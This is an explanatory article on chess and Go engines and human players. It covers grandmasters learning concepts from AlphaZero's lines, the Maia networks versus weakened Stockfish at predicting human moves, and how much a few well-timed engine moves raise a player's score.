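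The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved chess puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. Then they saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
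|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king. In one continuation, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained the weakness it created. On this concept, the grandmaster improved from zero to two correct answers out of four.

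This shows that experts can sometimes explain a move they wouldn't have found, once they see the moves that follow. But they don't always trust the new idea. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that in the final stage the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the results vary so much across the 13 concepts that it should be at least 0.3. Even so, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

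It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. They may have learned the specific concepts, or just realised that the puzzles tended to have strange answers and started looking for them. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less of a concern with players who already search for unusual moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to separate the two explanations. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, examples of the right concept did help more than random positions. The human experiment also didn't test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

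### A weakened engine doesn't play like a weaker person

People who want to practise against a chess engine often set it to their own rating, but the engine's mistakes may be nothing like those of a human player at that level. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this by checking how often chess programs chose the same move as the human player. They used about 500,000 positions for each of nine rating bands on Lichess, from 1,100 to 1,900. They weakened Stockfish by limiting how far it looked ahead, and used versions of Leela from different stages of training. They also trained nine networks, called Maia, each on 12 million games from a single rating band.

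| Program | Human moves predicted | Players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, limited search | 33–41% | Always the strongest |
| Leela, early to late versions | At most 46% | The weakest for early versions, the strongest for the latest |
| Maia | 46–53% | Those rated close to the players it learned from |

Weakening Stockfish didn't make it play more like a weak human. The strongest version tested best predicted the moves of almost every group of players, including those it would beat easily. One version of Leela predicted about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1,100, 1,500 or 1,900. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting people's serious mistakes. It used no search, and adding even a short one made its predictions worse.

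A rating therefore predicts a player's results without describing how they play. One player rated 1,500 might get good positions from the opening and misplay the endgame, while another does the reverse. *Matilda* (2026) reports that networks can identify individual players from their games with high accuracy, although this work doesn't separate style from strength. Even if KataGo without search gets the results of a weak professional, it doesn't necessarily make a weak professional's mistakes.

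Predicting moves is only a partial test of how human a program is. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that this test ignores the variety in people's choices. Suppose 60% of players choose one move in a position and 40% choose another. A program that always plays the more popular move gets the best possible prediction score, even though it never plays the move that 40% of players choose.

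Newer programs imitate people more flexibly and are better stand-ins for them than weakened engines are. Maia-2 uses a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) changes only this input to study how the network simulates different levels of skill. "Matilda" describes Maia-3, the subject of *Chessformer* (2026), as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. KataGo has a similar network for Go that can imitate players of different strengths and periods.

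### What a few engine moves are worth

People can easily mistake using a program for learning from it. The critic of Shin and colleagues describes an acquaintance who reached the top rank on a Go server and attributed this to studying with AI, but his games showed that he had been copying a program's moves in every one.

Even a little of this help can make a large difference. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had two copies of Stockfish play chess against each other at a rating of 1,500. In some games, Stockfish at its maximum rating of 3,190 chose a few of White's moves. Each average comes from a million games. The last column shows the improvement in rating points, calculated with the Elo formula.

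| Help for White | Average score | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | – |
| 1 move at a random time | 0.512 | None |
| 5 moves at random times | 0.585 | About 50 |
| 1 well-timed move | 0.705 | About 140 |
| 2 well-timed moves | 0.822 | About 255 |
| 4 well-timed moves (simpler timing rule) | 0.907 | About 385 |

One well-timed move helped almost three times as much as five random ones. The best results with one or two moves came from a helper that estimated how much a strong move would improve White's final score, and stepped in only when that gain looked good enough compared with the expected gain from waiting. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing when White needed help, which a player of that strength often can't tell.

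People would probably gain less, because they are worse at turning an advantage into a win. Keren compared the 1,500-rated engine with Lichess players rated 1,500 to 1,520. After reaching a position at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engine averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. Based on such differences, Keren estimates that one well-timed move would raise a human's average score from 0.51 to about 0.63, which is still a gain of about 85 Elo points.

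The estimate for humans is rough because it only adjusts for how well players use an advantage. When Stockfish plays below full strength, it adds random errors to its evaluations, which cause some of its mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's results suggest that weakened engines may need help at different moments than people with the same rating do. Keren also tested only one level of play. A grandmaster makes fewer large mistakes for an engine to correct but is much better at using any advantage it provides, so these results don't show how much a single move would be worth at the top level.
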